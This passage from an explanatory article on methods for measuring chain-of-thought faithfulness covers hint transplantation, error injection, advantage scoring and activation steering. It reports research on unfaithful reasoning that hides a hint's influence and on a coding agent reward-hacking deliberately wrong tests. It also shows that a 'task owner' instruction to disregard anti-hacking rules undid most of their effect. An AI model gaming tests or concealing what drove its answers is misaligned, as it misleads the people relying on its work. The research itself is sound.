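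Unnatural edits can also make an effect look too large. In Cetoli's test, between 62% and 97% of replies, depending on the model, became incoherent, repetitive or fixated on the odd word, but this doesn't show that "the" was essential to the argument.

### Moving hinted reasoning to a prompt without the hint

A model's reasoning sometimes doesn't mention the influence a researcher wants to trace. For example, if a prompt says that a professor thinks the answer is B, a model may choose B without mentioning the professor. There is then no sentence about the hint to remove, so Macar and colleagues moved the reasoning instead.

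They asked DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B multiple-choice questions from MMLU, each 100 times with a hint towards a wrong answer and 100 times without. They kept 40 questions on which the hint made the model choose the hinted answer at least ten percentage points more often. For each question, they picked one trace that ended in the hinted answer and didn't mention the hint.

They then placed the first sentence of this trace after a version of the prompt without the hint, and sampled 100 continuations. They repeated this with the first two sentences, the first three, and so on to the end of the trace. Any increase in how often the model gives the hinted answer must come through the transplanted sentences, because the prompt no longer contains the hint.

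The share of hinted answers usually rose gradually as Macar and colleagues transplanted more sentences, and no single sentence accounted for the effect. The word "Wait" also appeared 30% less often when the model had seen a hint. They call this "nudged reasoning", in which the hint slightly influences many choices, such as which fact to recall or whether to go back and check. Each choice is plausible enough that the model carries on from it even without the hint. Removing sentences one at a time would probably give each a low score, even though together they determine the answer.

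Some increase was inevitable, however, because every transplanted trace ended in the hinted answer. Any trace that concludes "so the answer is B" will make B more likely as its conclusion approaches, whether or not it was written with a hint. The blog post *Unfaithful CoT transfers across model families, and resistance isn't reasoning* tested this by transplanting the 14-billion-parameter model's traces into smaller models. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model from the same family, hinted traces raised the hinted answer from 30% to 93%, while traces written without a hint that reached the correct answer raised that answer from 33% to 91%.

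The rise alone is therefore not evidence of a hint. The original experiment does show that the reasoning text can carry the bias by itself. The blog post also reports duplicates in the published data, where 47 problems came from only 38 different questions, so the sample may be smaller than it appears.

### Recovery from errors and distractions

Models continued the biased reasoning because nothing in it looked obviously wrong, but they often react differently to a clear error. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) altered models' own traces and measured whether the models still reached the correct answer. In the mathematical part, they used 600 competition problems and nine models. They cut each trace at five points, from 10% to 90% of its length, and made one of seven changes.

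Three of the changes added a wrong step, a false mathematical fact or the beginning of an unrelated line of reasoning. Two others inserted a Wikipedia paragraph or random characters. The last two, which should have been harmless, added a step written by another model or paraphrased all the reasoning so far. The model then wrote eight continuations, and von Recum and colleagues counted the model as robust if at least five were correct.

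Most models were close to perfect on this measure. The share of sentences expressing doubt rose from its normal level of about 15% immediately after the change, then returned to that level within about five sentences. A wrong step made the reasoning of DeepSeek's 14-billion-parameter distilled model 10% longer on average, and a Wikipedia paragraph made it 54% longer. For QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from the Qwen family, the figures were 16% and 167%. These digressions barely affect task success, although they add a lot of text and temporarily increase doubt.

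The doubt seems to help. In a follow-up on logic problems, von Recum and colleagues added the word "Wait" right after the change. This raised the share of robust cases by 20.5 percentage points when the change was unrelated reasoning inserted a tenth of the way through, but by only 0.9 points when it was a wrong step at the same position.

Paraphrasing reduced accuracy most consistently, even though it preserved the meaning. It removed many expressions of doubt, and the models continued in the more confident style, expressing doubt in only 7.6% of later sentences. The 14-billion-parameter model's reasoning became 62% shorter. Replacing a passage with a paraphrase to test the effect of its wording would therefore also change how carefully the model works afterwards.

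Von Recum and colleagues used only problems that every model had already solved, so the high recovery rates may not apply to harder ones. *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (2026) explains why such a filter can mislead. A model may have answered correctly because the question was easy, or because it could reach the answer without its written reasoning. Damage to the reasoning matters less in both cases.

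Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, also kept only correctly answered questions, but compared tasks of different difficulty. They inserted errors into the reasoning of Gemma-2-9B, an ordinary chat model, and made it continue. The errors led to wrong answers in 3.9% of continuations on grade-school mathematics, 22.3% on MMLU and 40.9% on a set of hard reasoning tasks. The model's normal accuracy is 86.5% on the grade-school mathematics and 57.9% on the hard tasks. The types of error differed between mathematics and the other tasks, but difficulty mattered even when the type was the same. Changed numbers led to wrong answers in 64.5% of continuations on the hard set's multistep arithmetic.

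Recovery can also depend on which model wrote the text before the error. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (Silver, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which models finished solutions that had errors inserted into the first 100 tokens. On grade-school problems, an early version of QwQ-32B was correct in 66.4% of cases when it had written the opening itself, and in 24.0% when another model had written it. For the much larger DeepSeek-R1, the figures were 89.3% and 87.0%, so not all strong models share this weakness.

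A model can recover from an error without correcting it in the text. Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, inserted arithmetic mistakes into the reasoning of DeepSeek's distilled models on grade-school problems. In 55% to 78% of cases, depending on the model, the mistake was still uncorrected when the reasoning ended, but the final answer was right. The models openly corrected the mistake in fewer than 6% of cases. Counting expressions of doubt would miss most of these recoveries, and measuring task success would count them without showing how they happened.

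## Scoring steps by the chance of reaching the final answer

Researchers can also use task success to score the individual steps of an unaltered trace. They estimate the chance of reaching the right answer just before and just after a step, and take the difference. Du and colleagues use this difference to measure a step's importance. The method requires a way to check the final answer, but no embedding model or decision about which sentences count as similar.

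### Value and advantage

The definitions come from reinforcement learning. A reward is 1 if the finished response meets a chosen condition, such as a correct final answer, and 0 otherwise. Let s be the prefix and a the next step.

- The value V(s) is the average reward over everything the model might write from s onwards, so it is the probability of success from that point.
- The Q-value Q(s, a) is the same probability once the model has written step a.
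- The advantage is A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), the change in the probability of success that comes with writing the step.

If a model solves a problem in 30% of rollouts from some prefix, and in 75% after it writes "Let me convert the number to decimal", that sentence has an advantage of 0.45. Since the Q-value is the value of the next prefix, the advantages along a response add up to its last value minus its first. If a model solves a problem in 30% of attempts, the advantages of the steps in any successful response total 0.7.

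V(s) already averages over every step the model might write next, so the expected advantage of the next step is zero. Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026) point out in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* that this is true whether further reasoning improves or damages the answer the model could give now. The average advantage of all the steps a model writes therefore can't show whether its reasoning helps. An average gain appears only after selecting responses by how they ended. Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues (2026) proved in *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning* that the value never falls on average along responses that end correctly. If a category of steps has a positive average advantage among correct responses, part of that comes from the selection.

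### The correct answer or the model's own answer

The reward can go to the correct answer or to the answer the original response gave. Rewarding the correct answer identifies the steps that helped solve the problem, but rewarding the original answer is better for explaining the model's behaviour because it identifies the steps that led to that answer. When the original response is wrong, a step's two scores often have opposite signs, because an arithmetic slip can lower the chance of the correct answer and raise the chance of the wrong one. Du and colleagues call the score based on the original answer self-advantage and use it for most of their analyses.

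Under the own-answer reward, the last value is always close to 1, so the self-advantages in a response total about 1 minus the first value. A response to a hard problem usually starts with a low value, so its self-advantages usually have a larger total. Responses to AIME problems almost always contained a step with a large self-advantage, and responses to easier problems contained one less often. Du and colleagues take this as a sign that reasoning matters more on hard problems, but the lower starting values partly explain it.

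A high chance of repeating an answer is some evidence that the answer is right. *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) reports that resampling a response from partway through reproduces the original answer more often when that answer was correct. But Bachmann and colleagues found that wrong answers can be just as stable, so the own-answer reward can't replace the correct-answer reward.

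### Two self-checks that look alike

Du and colleagues took 30 problems from each of six mathematics benchmarks: three years of AIME, the somewhat easier AMC 23, MATH500 and the grade-school set GSM8K. Three Qwen3 models, with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, each generated ten responses per problem with their long "thinking" mode switched off. The smallest model also answered problems from AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and GSM8K with thinking on. They split the responses into steps at blank lines and sampled 50 rollouts per step, at temperature 1.0 and top-p 0.95. They left out thinking responses of more than 600 steps, about a fifth of the total, which may well have the most digressions.

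One trace is a long attempt at a competition geometry problem. At step 220 the model writes that the problem setup may contain an error and that it will check again. At step 305 it writes that the coordinates of point A may be wrong. Both steps begin with "Alternatively" and look like the same kind of self-check. Step 220 doesn't change the chance of reaching the final answer, which is correct, but step 305 uncovers a sign error in the position of one point and raises that chance from about 52% to about 94%, an advantage of 0.42.

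Even an advantage of 0.42 may understate how much the correction mattered. About half of the rollouts from just before step 305 reach the right answer anyway, and some of them presumably find the sign error later. The advantage measures how much noticing the error at step 305 raises the chance of a right answer above the average for those rollouts.

*When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) found similarly uneven effects in successful traces from a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. Most self-corrections changed the success rate little, some lowered it, and a few raised it a lot. The paper measures changes in the logarithm of the success rate, so a rise from 1% to 2% counts as much as one from 50% to 100%.

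### Separating jumps from noise

With 50 rollouts at each prefix, comparing two neighbouring prefixes reliably detects only changes of about 0.28 or more when the value is near one half. Testing hundreds of steps separately also produces many false alarms. Du and colleagues instead assume that the value stays level for a stretch of steps and then jumps, and they use changepoint detection to find the jumps.

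The procedure works as follows:

1. An algorithm divides the trace into level stretches that fit the rollout counts as well as possible. It charges a penalty for every boundary, so that it doesn't follow the noise. Du and colleagues set the penalty so that at most 2% of simulated traces with no change would receive any boundary.
2. They pool all the rollouts in the stretches on either side of a boundary and keep it only if the jump exceeds 0.1 with a probability of at least 95%.
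3. They discard the boundary if the data can't place the jump at a single step.

Pooling rollouts across steps makes small jumps detectable. Detecting a jump of 0.1 between two single prefixes would take about 392 rollouts at each. A stretch of 25 steps contains 1,250. Du and colleagues call steps that pass all the tests "consequential". Of 17,310 boundaries, 10,061 passed the size test, and 7,563 of those could also be placed at one step.

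These jumps are almost certainly real. When Du and colleagues split the 50 rollouts at random into halves and chose steps using one half, 97% to 99% of the chosen steps passed again on the other half. Separate tests of each step replicated in only 10% to 36% of cases. But the procedure misses many moderate effects, so a step without the label may still matter. In simulations, it found the exact step of a 0.15 jump only about half the time. When the value rose evenly over five steps, it wrongly credited the rise to a single step in 81% of simulations.

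### Judging importance from the text

Du and colleagues tested whether judge models could tell steps like the two geometry checks apart by reading them. They gave each judge the problem, the correct answer, the full response and one step, and asked it to estimate that step's advantage. They then compared each judge's ranking of the steps with the consequential labels.

Du and colleagues score rankings by PR-AUC, which averages the share of correct picks as one goes down the ranking. A random ranking scores about 0.018, because 1.8% of the steps are consequential. A perfect ranking would score 1, but the labels contain noise. To estimate a realistic ceiling, they ranked steps using half of the rollouts and tested that ranking against labels from the other half, which gave about 0.6. The best judge, a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model, scored 0.065.

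Fine-tuning helped much more with incorrect responses than with correct ones. Du and colleagues fine-tuned models of four sizes, which they call critics, on rollout results from the same generator. On held-out problems, the critics scored 0.28 to 0.30 on steps in incorrect responses, but only 0.065 to 0.10 on steps in correct ones. Part of the difference may be because incorrect responses often have a consequential step that states the final answer, which gives the critics an easy clue.

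The largest critic was hardly better than the smallest, which suggests that poor reading skill isn't the main obstacle. Advantage depends on what the model would otherwise have written, which the response doesn't contain. A critic could learn some of it from other responses by the same model, but an outside judge would have to guess.

### Detours that put the answer at risk

A detour that always returns to the same answer, such as the 200-token arithmetic check, has zero advantage at every step, because every rollout started inside it also returns to that answer.

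Zhou and colleagues created detours of almost this kind. They took 90 points at which a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model would have answered correctly if stopped, and inserted a sentence that claimed to have found an error and named a wrong answer. When they forced an answer right after it, only 32.2% of the answers were correct, and 64.4% matched the wrong answer in the sentence. When they let the model continue, 93.6% of continuations ended correctly, compared with 94.4% without the insertion. The sentence's advantage was therefore only about −0.01. (It was also handwritten, which may have weakened its effect.)

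A detour lowers the value only if it reduces the chance of reaching the answer. If the value drops from 0.9 to 0.5 at one step and returns to 0.9 at a later one, the steps score −0.4 and +0.4. Both scores are accurate. After the detour began, 40 more rollouts in every hundred failed, although this response succeeded. The scores cancel in the total, but a ranking by advantage would put the recovery among the best steps in the response, even though it only restored the earlier chance of success. To identify real progress, a researcher has to compare the value after the recovery with the value before the drop.

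Bachmann and colleagues describe such a case in Qwen2.5-7B. The model had to find the smallest radius for a shape that depended on the sides of a box. It used a valid standard inequality that gave too loose a bound, and the value dropped sharply. The value recovered when the model wrote that two of the sides must be equal.

They defined a tangent as a fall of at least 30 percentage points and counted tangents in correct responses to AIME 2024 problems that the model didn't always solve. Tangents appeared in 5% of responses from Qwen2.5-1.5B, 18% from Qwen3-32B, 40% from Llama-3.1-70B and 41% from Qwen3-0.6B. With 128 rollouts per prefix, noise would rarely produce a fall that large. The model recovered from every tangent, since all these responses ended correctly.

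### Six shapes of a trajectory

Du and colleagues also sort whole responses by the course of their value. They call a value high if at least 32 of the 50 rollouts reach the reference answer, which makes it fairly certain that the true probability exceeds one half. The six patterns are:

- High throughout: the value is high at every step.
- Gradual climb: it starts below the cut-off and ends high, and no single step supplies half of the rise.
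- Sudden climb: it starts below the cut-off and ends high, and one step supplies at least half of the rise.
- Dip and recover: it starts and ends high but falls below the cut-off in between.
- Reached high but ends low: it is high at some point but not at the end.
- Never high: it stays below the cut-off.

Digressions that endanger the answer belong under "dip and recover", but the category counts them only roughly. A dip must fall below the cut-off, so a drop from 0.66 to 0.60 qualifies but a larger one from 0.96 to 0.66 doesn't. Du and colleagues warn that the category also misses some recoveries, because a response that starts low, becomes high, dips and recovers counts as a climb. Noise also creates false dips. If the true value were 0.7 at every step, about one estimate in seven would fall below the cut-off, and a response of 100 steps would almost certainly contain at least one false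 dip.

When a response reaches a high value and then loses it, the trajectory can show where to restart. *Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (2026) took failed AIME 2026 traces from Qwen3-4B and sampled 16 continuations from each of ten evenly spaced prefixes. In the traces shown, continuations from early prefixes often succeeded, but the success rate dropped sharply at a later prefix and stayed low. Cutting such a trace before the drop keeps the useful reasoning.

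Gonzàlez I Català, Bibiane-Schönlieb and colleagues (2026), in *Answer-Distribution Trajectories*, follow the probabilities of all the possible answers. They call a correct response a "detour success" if the correct answer starts as the most likely one, loses the lead and regains it. They also compare the total movement of the distribution with the distance between its first and last positions. If there are only two possible answers and the probability of one goes from 0.9 to 0.5 and back, the total movement is 0.8 and the net distance is zero. The total movement distinguishes this response from one in which nothing changed, where both numbers would be zero.

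Total movement is hard to estimate well, though. They used 16 rollouts at every sixteenth token, or 256 rollouts for a 240-token response. If two answers stayed equally likely throughout, the true total would be zero, but sampling noise would add an average of 0.14 at each of the 15 intervals, making the estimated total about 2.1.

### Responses whose value is high from the first step

Du and colleagues found that better models have more responses in the "high throughout" category. When value was measured by the correct answer, the category's share rose from 24% to 61% when the 1.7-billion-parameter model used its thinking mode. Without thinking, the share was 25% for the 1.7-billion-parameter model and 39% for the 8-billion-parameter model. Almost all of the increase came from responses that would otherwise never have had a high value. They infer that more problems are "effectively solved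 before the response begins".

That conclusion doesn't follow, because the rollouts from the first step include all of the model's later reasoning. A high first value shows that the model usually finds the answer, but not that it already has the answer at that step. The average value at the start is also the model's success rate, so a model that solves more problems should have more responses with a high first value, even if every solution depends on long reasoning.

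To find out whether the answer is already settled, one has to make the model answer at the same point. Zhou and colleagues call the chance that this forced answer is correct the "commitment", and they call the value the "verdict". Two prefixes can both have a verdict of 50% while the first has a commitment of 75% and the second has a commitment of 25%. Stopping would raise accuracy by 25 points at the first prefix and lower it by 25 points at the second.

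They measured this difference at 379 points where the 1.5-billion-parameter model already had a correct answer to a MATH-500 problem. Continuing lowered accuracy by 3.6 percentage points on average (95% confidence interval 2.2 to 5.2). At 348 of these points, all four new continuations kept the correct answer. Digressions that make the model lose a correct answer therefore seem to be rare on these problems, and a few problems account for most of them.

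Du and colleagues found that the model's wrong answers were seldom likely from the start. The answer it eventually gave had a high value throughout in only 1% to 3% of incorrect responses without thinking and 12.4% with thinking. With thinking, the model usually approached its wrong answer gradually (59% of incorrect responses, against 24% for a sudden climb). Without thinking, sudden climbs were somewhat more common than gradual ones.

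A hint in the prompt can determine the answer much earlier. Du and colleagues asked the thinking model to judge 100 personal anecdotes in which most readers had blamed the author. Without a hint, 58% of responses contained a consequential step, compared with 15% when the prompt mentioned an expert who thought the author was not in the wrong. With the hint, the model agreed with the expert in 95% of cases. The hint evidently made one conclusion likely before the reasoning started. The model might still have needed some reasoning to reach it, since rollouts from every prefix included the remaining reasoning.

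### Necessity, advantage and KL

A step can be logically necessary and still have zero advantage if the model would have supplied an equivalent step anyway, as in the logical expression example. Some researchers consider this a defect because they define importance by what would have happened without the step. An appendix by Du and colleagues shows exactly how the two ideas are related.

Let π be the probability that the model writes step a after prefix s, and let Q′ be the average chance of success if it writes something else. The value is then V = π · Q + (1 − π) · Q′. Subtracting this from Q gives

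A = (1 − π) · (Q − Q′), and so Q − Q′ = A / (1 − π).

The difference Q − Q′ is the leave-one-out advantage, the signed counterpart of counterfactual importance. If the model nearly always writes the step, π is close to 1, and the ordinary advantage is tiny even when the leave-one-out advantage is large.

The table applies five measures to the made-up plan from earlier. Rollouts succeed 80% of the time if the model writes or restates the plan, and 20% of the time if it does something else.

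| Measure | Question it answers | Model restates the step half the time | Model restates the step 99% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value after the step | How likely is success from here? | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Advantage | How much did writing the step change the chance of success? | 0.30 | 0.006 |
| Leave-one-out advantage | How much better is this step than a different one? | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Resampling importance | How much did writing the step change the distribution of answers? | 0.22 nats | 0.0001 nats |
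| Counterfactual importance | How different would the answers be after a step with another meaning? | 0.83 nats | 0.83 nats |

Advantage is suited to finding the points where a response could have gone either way. Necessity, the leave-one-out version, is suited to finding what the solution relies on, but it is hard to measure for steps that a model almost always writes. In the last column, only one rollout in a hundred would contain a real alternative, and dividing the advantage by 0.01 would multiply its error by a hundred.

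The formula also doesn't define what counts as the same step. If only identical wording counts, π is close to zero for almost any long sentence, and the two advantages are nearly equal. Grouping sentences by meaning requires a similarity threshold again. For this reason, Du and colleagues didn't measure the leave-one-out advantage.

They object that KL scores have no sign, which rules them out when the aim is to separate helpful steps from harmful ones. KL also gives more weight to changes near certainty. A rise in the chance of success from 50% to 60% scores 0.02 nats, while a rise from 89% to 99% scores 0.17, although both steps have an advantage of 0.1. Whether the second rise deserves eight times the credit depends on how much you value reliability.

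KL doesn't require a target, so it also covers shifts among answers that the response didn't give. Self-advantage would detect the fork between $3,528 and $504 only if the response ended in one of those two answers.

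## Steering a model's internal activations and counting behaviours in its responses

Calculating advantage requires a target answer. For behaviours such as flattering, lying or cheating on a test, researchers instead compare how often the model does them with and without an intervention. One common intervention is steering, which changes the model's activations while it writes.

Steering uses a direction in the space of activations, written as a vector v of length 1. At one layer of the network, a program replaces the activation vector h with

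h + s · v,

where s is the strength. It does this for every token the model generates. A negative strength pushes the other way.

Judge models can score responses for a trait or for an action. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) uses a judge model to rate from 0 to 100 how strongly a response expresses a trait, and to extract the decision, such as how many dollars the model shares with another player. The two measures can differ, since the model may sound more generous but still share the same amount.

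### Reward hacking at several strengths

Reward hacking means satisfying the test of success without doing the task. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce it in Qwen3.5-27B, which worked as a coding agent on 30 programming tasks. The tests for these tasks were deliberately wrong, so the model could pass them only by cheating, for example by writing special cases for them. The honest course was to submit a proper solution even though it would fail them.

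The model attempted each of the 30 tasks twice, for 60 runs per setting, and a run could take three to four hours. It had cheated before on ten of the tasks, so the baseline rate applies to this mixture and not to programming in general. The model also attempted the original tasks, which had correct tests, as a check on its ability.

Meek and colleagues computed one direction as the difference between the average activations over sentences in which the model planned a hack and those in which it declined to, after adjusting for the rest of each run. They trained another direction to make sentences such as "I should not cheat here" more probable and sentences from real hacks less probable. The table shows the results of adding each direction to discourage hacking. The column for neither outcome covers the remaining runs, including those that never submitted anything.

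| Setting | Hacked | Submitted honestly | Neither | Solved the original task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 27% | 60% | 13% | 75% |
| Contrast direction, strength 2 | 3% | 80% | 17% | 72% |
| Contrast direction, strength 4 | 2% | 88% | 10% | 70% |
| Contrast direction, strength 6 | 0% | 78% | 22% | 77% |
| Contrast direction, strength 8 | 0% | 77% | 23% | 70% |
| Trained direction, strength 12 | 0% | 88% | 12% | 77% |
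| Trained direction, strength 16 | 0% | 92% | 8% | 82% |
| Trained direction, strength 20 | 0% | 95% | 5% | 72% |
| Written rules in the prompt, no steering | 2% | 78% | 20% | 77% |

The fall in hacking is far too large to be noise, but the changes in ability could be noise. Meek and colleagues note that one trained direction "even slightly increased capabilities to 82%", but with 60 runs in each condition, the standard error of that seven-point difference is about seven points.

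A next-token measure could hardly have produced this table, because the decision that leads to a hack may come anywhere in the reasoning, and the runs Meek and colleagues used to build the directions averaged roughly 80,000 tokens.

Written rules did about as well as steering. Meek and colleagues argue that rules are more fragile, because adding one sentence from the "task owner" telling the model to disregard them undid most of the benefit. But they didn't test a steered model with that sentence, so the result doesn't show that steering is more robust.

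### Does the direction itself matter?

A lower rate doesn't by itself show that the model's hacking depends on this direction. Hacking takes several deliberate steps, and perhaps any disturbance of the same size would disrupt them. The standard control is to add random directions of equal length. None of the 20 steering settings that Meek and colleagues report uses a random direction.

Two other results are partial evidence that the steering did not simply disrupt the model. The steered model still solved most of the original tasks, which a general disruption should have made harder. When the model wrote short stories whose main character faces an awkward question, steering along the contrast direction towards hacking made the character lie more often, and steering away from hacking made it lie somewhat less often (20 stories for each of six prompts at each strength). If the steering only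 caused random damage, reversing it would not be expected to reverse the effect.

Adding a direction shows only that the push is enough to change behaviour. A variant called capping provides better evidence that the model's own activations along the direction contribute. The projection v · h measures how far an activation vector points along v, and capping lowers it only where it exceeds a threshold τ:

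h − max(0, v · h − τ) · v.

With τ = 0, a projection of 3 becomes 0, and a projection of −6 stays as it is. This cap reduced hacking from 27% to 10%, and lower caps reduced it further, to 0% at −12 and −16.

It is less clear what the direction represents. Meek and colleagues found that its honest end overlaps with a direction for being about to act, because the model usually declines to hack just before it submits. Steering may therefore lower the hacking rate either by making the model more honest or by making it quicker to give up and submit its failing solution.

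### What zero hacks in 60 runs means

In eight of the 20 steering settings, none of the 60 runs hacked. That doesn't make the true rate zero. If the rate is p, the chance of seeing no case in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3, so for small p

p ≈ 3/n.

By the rule of three, if a behaviour never occurs in n runs, the 95% upper limit on its rate is about 3/n, which is 5% for 60 runs. Meek and colleagues give 4%, from a different formula. The settings with no hacks are therefore statistically indistinguishable from those with one or two.

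The rule also assumes that runs are independent, but the 60 runs were two attempts at each of 30 tasks. If both attempts at a task always had the same outcome, the effective number of runs would be 30 and the limit would be 10%. At a rate of 5%, an agent that handles 10,000 similar tasks could hack 500 times. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would take 3,000 runs without a hack. At three hours each, those runs would take 9,000 hours, or more than a year, on one graphics processor.

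### Unusable answers and collateral changes

A falling rate can also mean that the model has stopped producing usable text. Meek and colleagues checked for this on 309 prompts outside programming. The unsteered model hacked in 42% of its answers, and a judge found 4% degenerate. Steering with a trained direction at strength 24 reduced hacks to 12%, with 6% of answers degenerate. Raising the strength to 28 reduced hacks to 6%, but degenerate answers rose to 11%, so the share of honest, complete answers barely changed, from 82% to 83%.

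Removing degenerate answers before counting hacks would repeat the error of discarding rollouts in which a removed idea returned. Reporting all the outcomes side by side avoids this error. Another approach is to choose the steering strength beforehand. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) does this by searching for the highest strength at which a grader model still rates the text as coherent.

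Steering can change more than intended even when the text remains coherent. Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference*, measured these unintended changes with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. These directions, called features, often correspond to recognisable concepts. Changing one feature can disturb others that point partly the same way, so they trained versions of Gemma 2 2B with a penalty that pushed the features towards right angles with each other.

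They then had the models solve school mathematics problems while a program replaced the feature for one male first name with the feature for another. Ideally, only the name would change. Across 3,960 cases, the new name appeared in 62.2% of solutions without the penalty and in 74.9% with the strictest penalty. Accuracy didn't differ significantly.

To measure changes in the rest of the text, they used ROUGE-L recall, which compares the steered solution with the unsteered one:

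ROUGE-L recall = (length of the longest common subsequence) / (number of tokens in the unsteered text).

The longest common subsequence is the longest series of tokens that occurs in both texts in the same order, not necessarily side by side. Recall was 0.763 without the penalty, 0.746 and 0.730 at the two intermediate levels, and 0.773 with the strictest penalty. The gain from the strictest penalty is small, and the confidence intervals with and without it overlap. The intervals are probably too narrow, because all 3,960 cases come from 30 problems. Even with the strictest penalty, almost a quarter of the original tokens were lost, which is surely more than a change of name requires.

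Much of this loss may be harmless rewording, because ROUGE-L recall counts every such rephrasing as a loss. In one example, Miller and colleagues replaced the feature for "Mike" with one for aquariums. The model wrote about Aquaman instead, rephrased parts of the solution and reached the same answer, 624.

A digression, on the other hand, can leave ROUGE-L recall unchanged. If the steered model inserts a 200-token check and otherwise repeats the original solution word for word, recall is still 1, because added text doesn't affect it. A single wrong digit in a 100-token solution lowers recall only to 0.99. ROUGE-L measures preserved wording, so it should be used alongside a measure of task success.

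### Predicting the effect from the next token

Counting behaviours takes so many responses that a cheap way of choosing directions in advance would be useful. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, proposed a next-token score for the features of a sparse autoencoder. They first list the 20 tokens that a feature promotes most when applied directly to the output layer. Then they steer strongly with the feature on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and take the best-ranked of those tokens. With r as its rank, p as its probability and |V| as the size of the vocabulary, the output score is the increase in

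(1 − r/|V|) · p

caused by the steering. Arad and colleagues tested it on 100 random features from each layer of two Gemma models. For each feature they generated 50 texts of up to 20 tokens and counted how often the feature's own 20 tokens appeared. The average was 0.5 to 0.6 per text for all features and 1.1 to 1.4 for those with a score above 0.9. Discarding the same number of features at random made no difference.

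The score clearly has some predictive value, but this test favours it because the texts are very short and the measure of success counts the same 20 tokens as the score. On AxBench, a separate benchmark for steering, keeping only features with a score of at least 0.1 raised the result from 0.293 to 0.546 at one layer and from 0.387 to 0.470 at another. The claimed two- to threefold improvement compares these results with AxBench's published figures for such features, 0.191 and 0.140. Compared with Arad and colleagues' unfiltered features, the gains are 1.9-fold and 1.2-fold. Simply prompting the model scored over 1.07 at both layers.

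An intervention can also have a large next-token effect and still produce useless text. Well-chosen steering with a feature for hair produced a sentence about a girl in a crowd whose hair was a mess. Stronger steering produced the word "hair" over and over, although the probability of "hair" as the next token would be very high.

It is reasonable to discard a feature that barely affects the next token. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) drops features that change the next-token probabilities by less than 0.01 in total. Even with this filter, up to 46% of the features at one layer failed to respond within the range of strengths tested. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that choosing features by their statistical association with a behaviour doesn't reliably find the best ones either.

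The reward-hacking experiment is evidence both for and against next-token measures. Meek and colleagues trained their most effective direction only on the probabilities of fixed sentences, and its effect carried over to runs lasting hours. But nobody would have picked that direction from their list of the words each direction promotes, because its honest end gave mostly digits, while the hacking end of the contrast direction gave "trick" and "disguise".

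### Results from other models

Meek and colleagues steered a single model, and effects of this kind often don't carry over to other models. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested three methods on up to 36 models from 14 families. One of them, DoLa, adjusts the next-token probabilities by comparing the last layer's prediction with an earlier layer's, which is supposed to make the output more factual. Its inventors had reported results only for the first Llama models.

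Da Silva and colleagues measured the score each model gave to the true answers in TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite plausible falsehoods. DoLa raised the score from 0.41 to 0.52 for the first 7-billion-parameter Llama. The score stayed at 0.49 for Llama 3 8B and fell from 0.63 to 0.46 for Qwen 2 72B. The other two methods, which insert activations from worked examples of a task, also worked much better on some models than on others.

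These tests used fixed answer options and one-word tasks such as naming antonyms, so they provide little evidence about long responses. However, they show that a steering result can fail to generalise even in settings this simple.

### Steered responses that return to the question

Steering can cause a digression that the model then abandons. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, gave five models 38 requests for explanations and steered them towards unrelated topics. In one case, they asked Llama-3.3-70B to explain how to calculate probabilities while activating a feature for body positions. The model began by discussing standing, sitting and lying down, wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and then explained probability, with a stray reference to optics.

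A judge model divided each response into attempts and scored each attempt from 0 to 100. In this example the scores were 0 and 75. The 70-billion-parameter model made more than one attempt in 7.4% of 4,877 steered responses, and its last attempt was better than its first in 3.8%. The four smaller models improved from first attempt to last in less than 1% of their responses.

McKenzie and colleagues ran the controls that the reward-hacking study lacks. Without steering, none of 7,892 responses contained a second attempt, so by the rule of three the normal rate is below 0.04%. Steering with directions taken from random Wikipedia articles produced a successful return in 3.6% of 278 responses, so the effect doesn't depend on how the direction was made.

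They also used the rate to test the importance of 26 features that differ between on-topic and off-topic text. Switching these off during steering reduced successful returns from 3.8% to 2.8%, while switching off random features with similar activity gave a rate of 4.2%, within the noise of the original. The average score of the first attempt hardly changed, so measuring only the start of the response would have missed the effect. Detecting it took nearly 4,900 responses per condition; with 60, each condition would be expected to produce about two successful returns.

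Their comparison of strengths is much weaker. It used about 226 responses at each of ten strengths, and successful returns peaked at 1.0%, or about two responses. Returns are plausibly most frequent at intermediate strengths, since weak steering causes no digression and strong steering destroys the text, but the exact position of the peak is uncertain.

The rate of returns doesn't directly measure resistance to steering either. When McKenzie and colleagues gave the off-topic openings to the model without steering, it restarted more often than in comparable steered runs (7% to 13.5% of the time, against 2% to 3%). Having its own irrelevant text in context is evidently enough to make the model restart.

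### How the rubric decides what counts

The judge was instructed to count a new attempt only when the model explicitly started over, with a phrase such as "Let me try again." A response that drifted back to the question without comment therefore counted as a single attempt, not as a return. A rubric based only on whether the response eventually answered the question would not penalise digressions, with or without an explicit restart, whereas one based on how much of the text was relevant would penalise both kinds in proportion to their length.

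The same choice arises with reward hacking. A model may consider a hack, reject it and finish honestly. Counting runs by their outcome classes such a run as honest, but the judge that labelled single sentences marked some of these deliberations as hacking. Meek and colleagues therefore needed a second round of judging to keep only the sentences in which the model committed to a hack.

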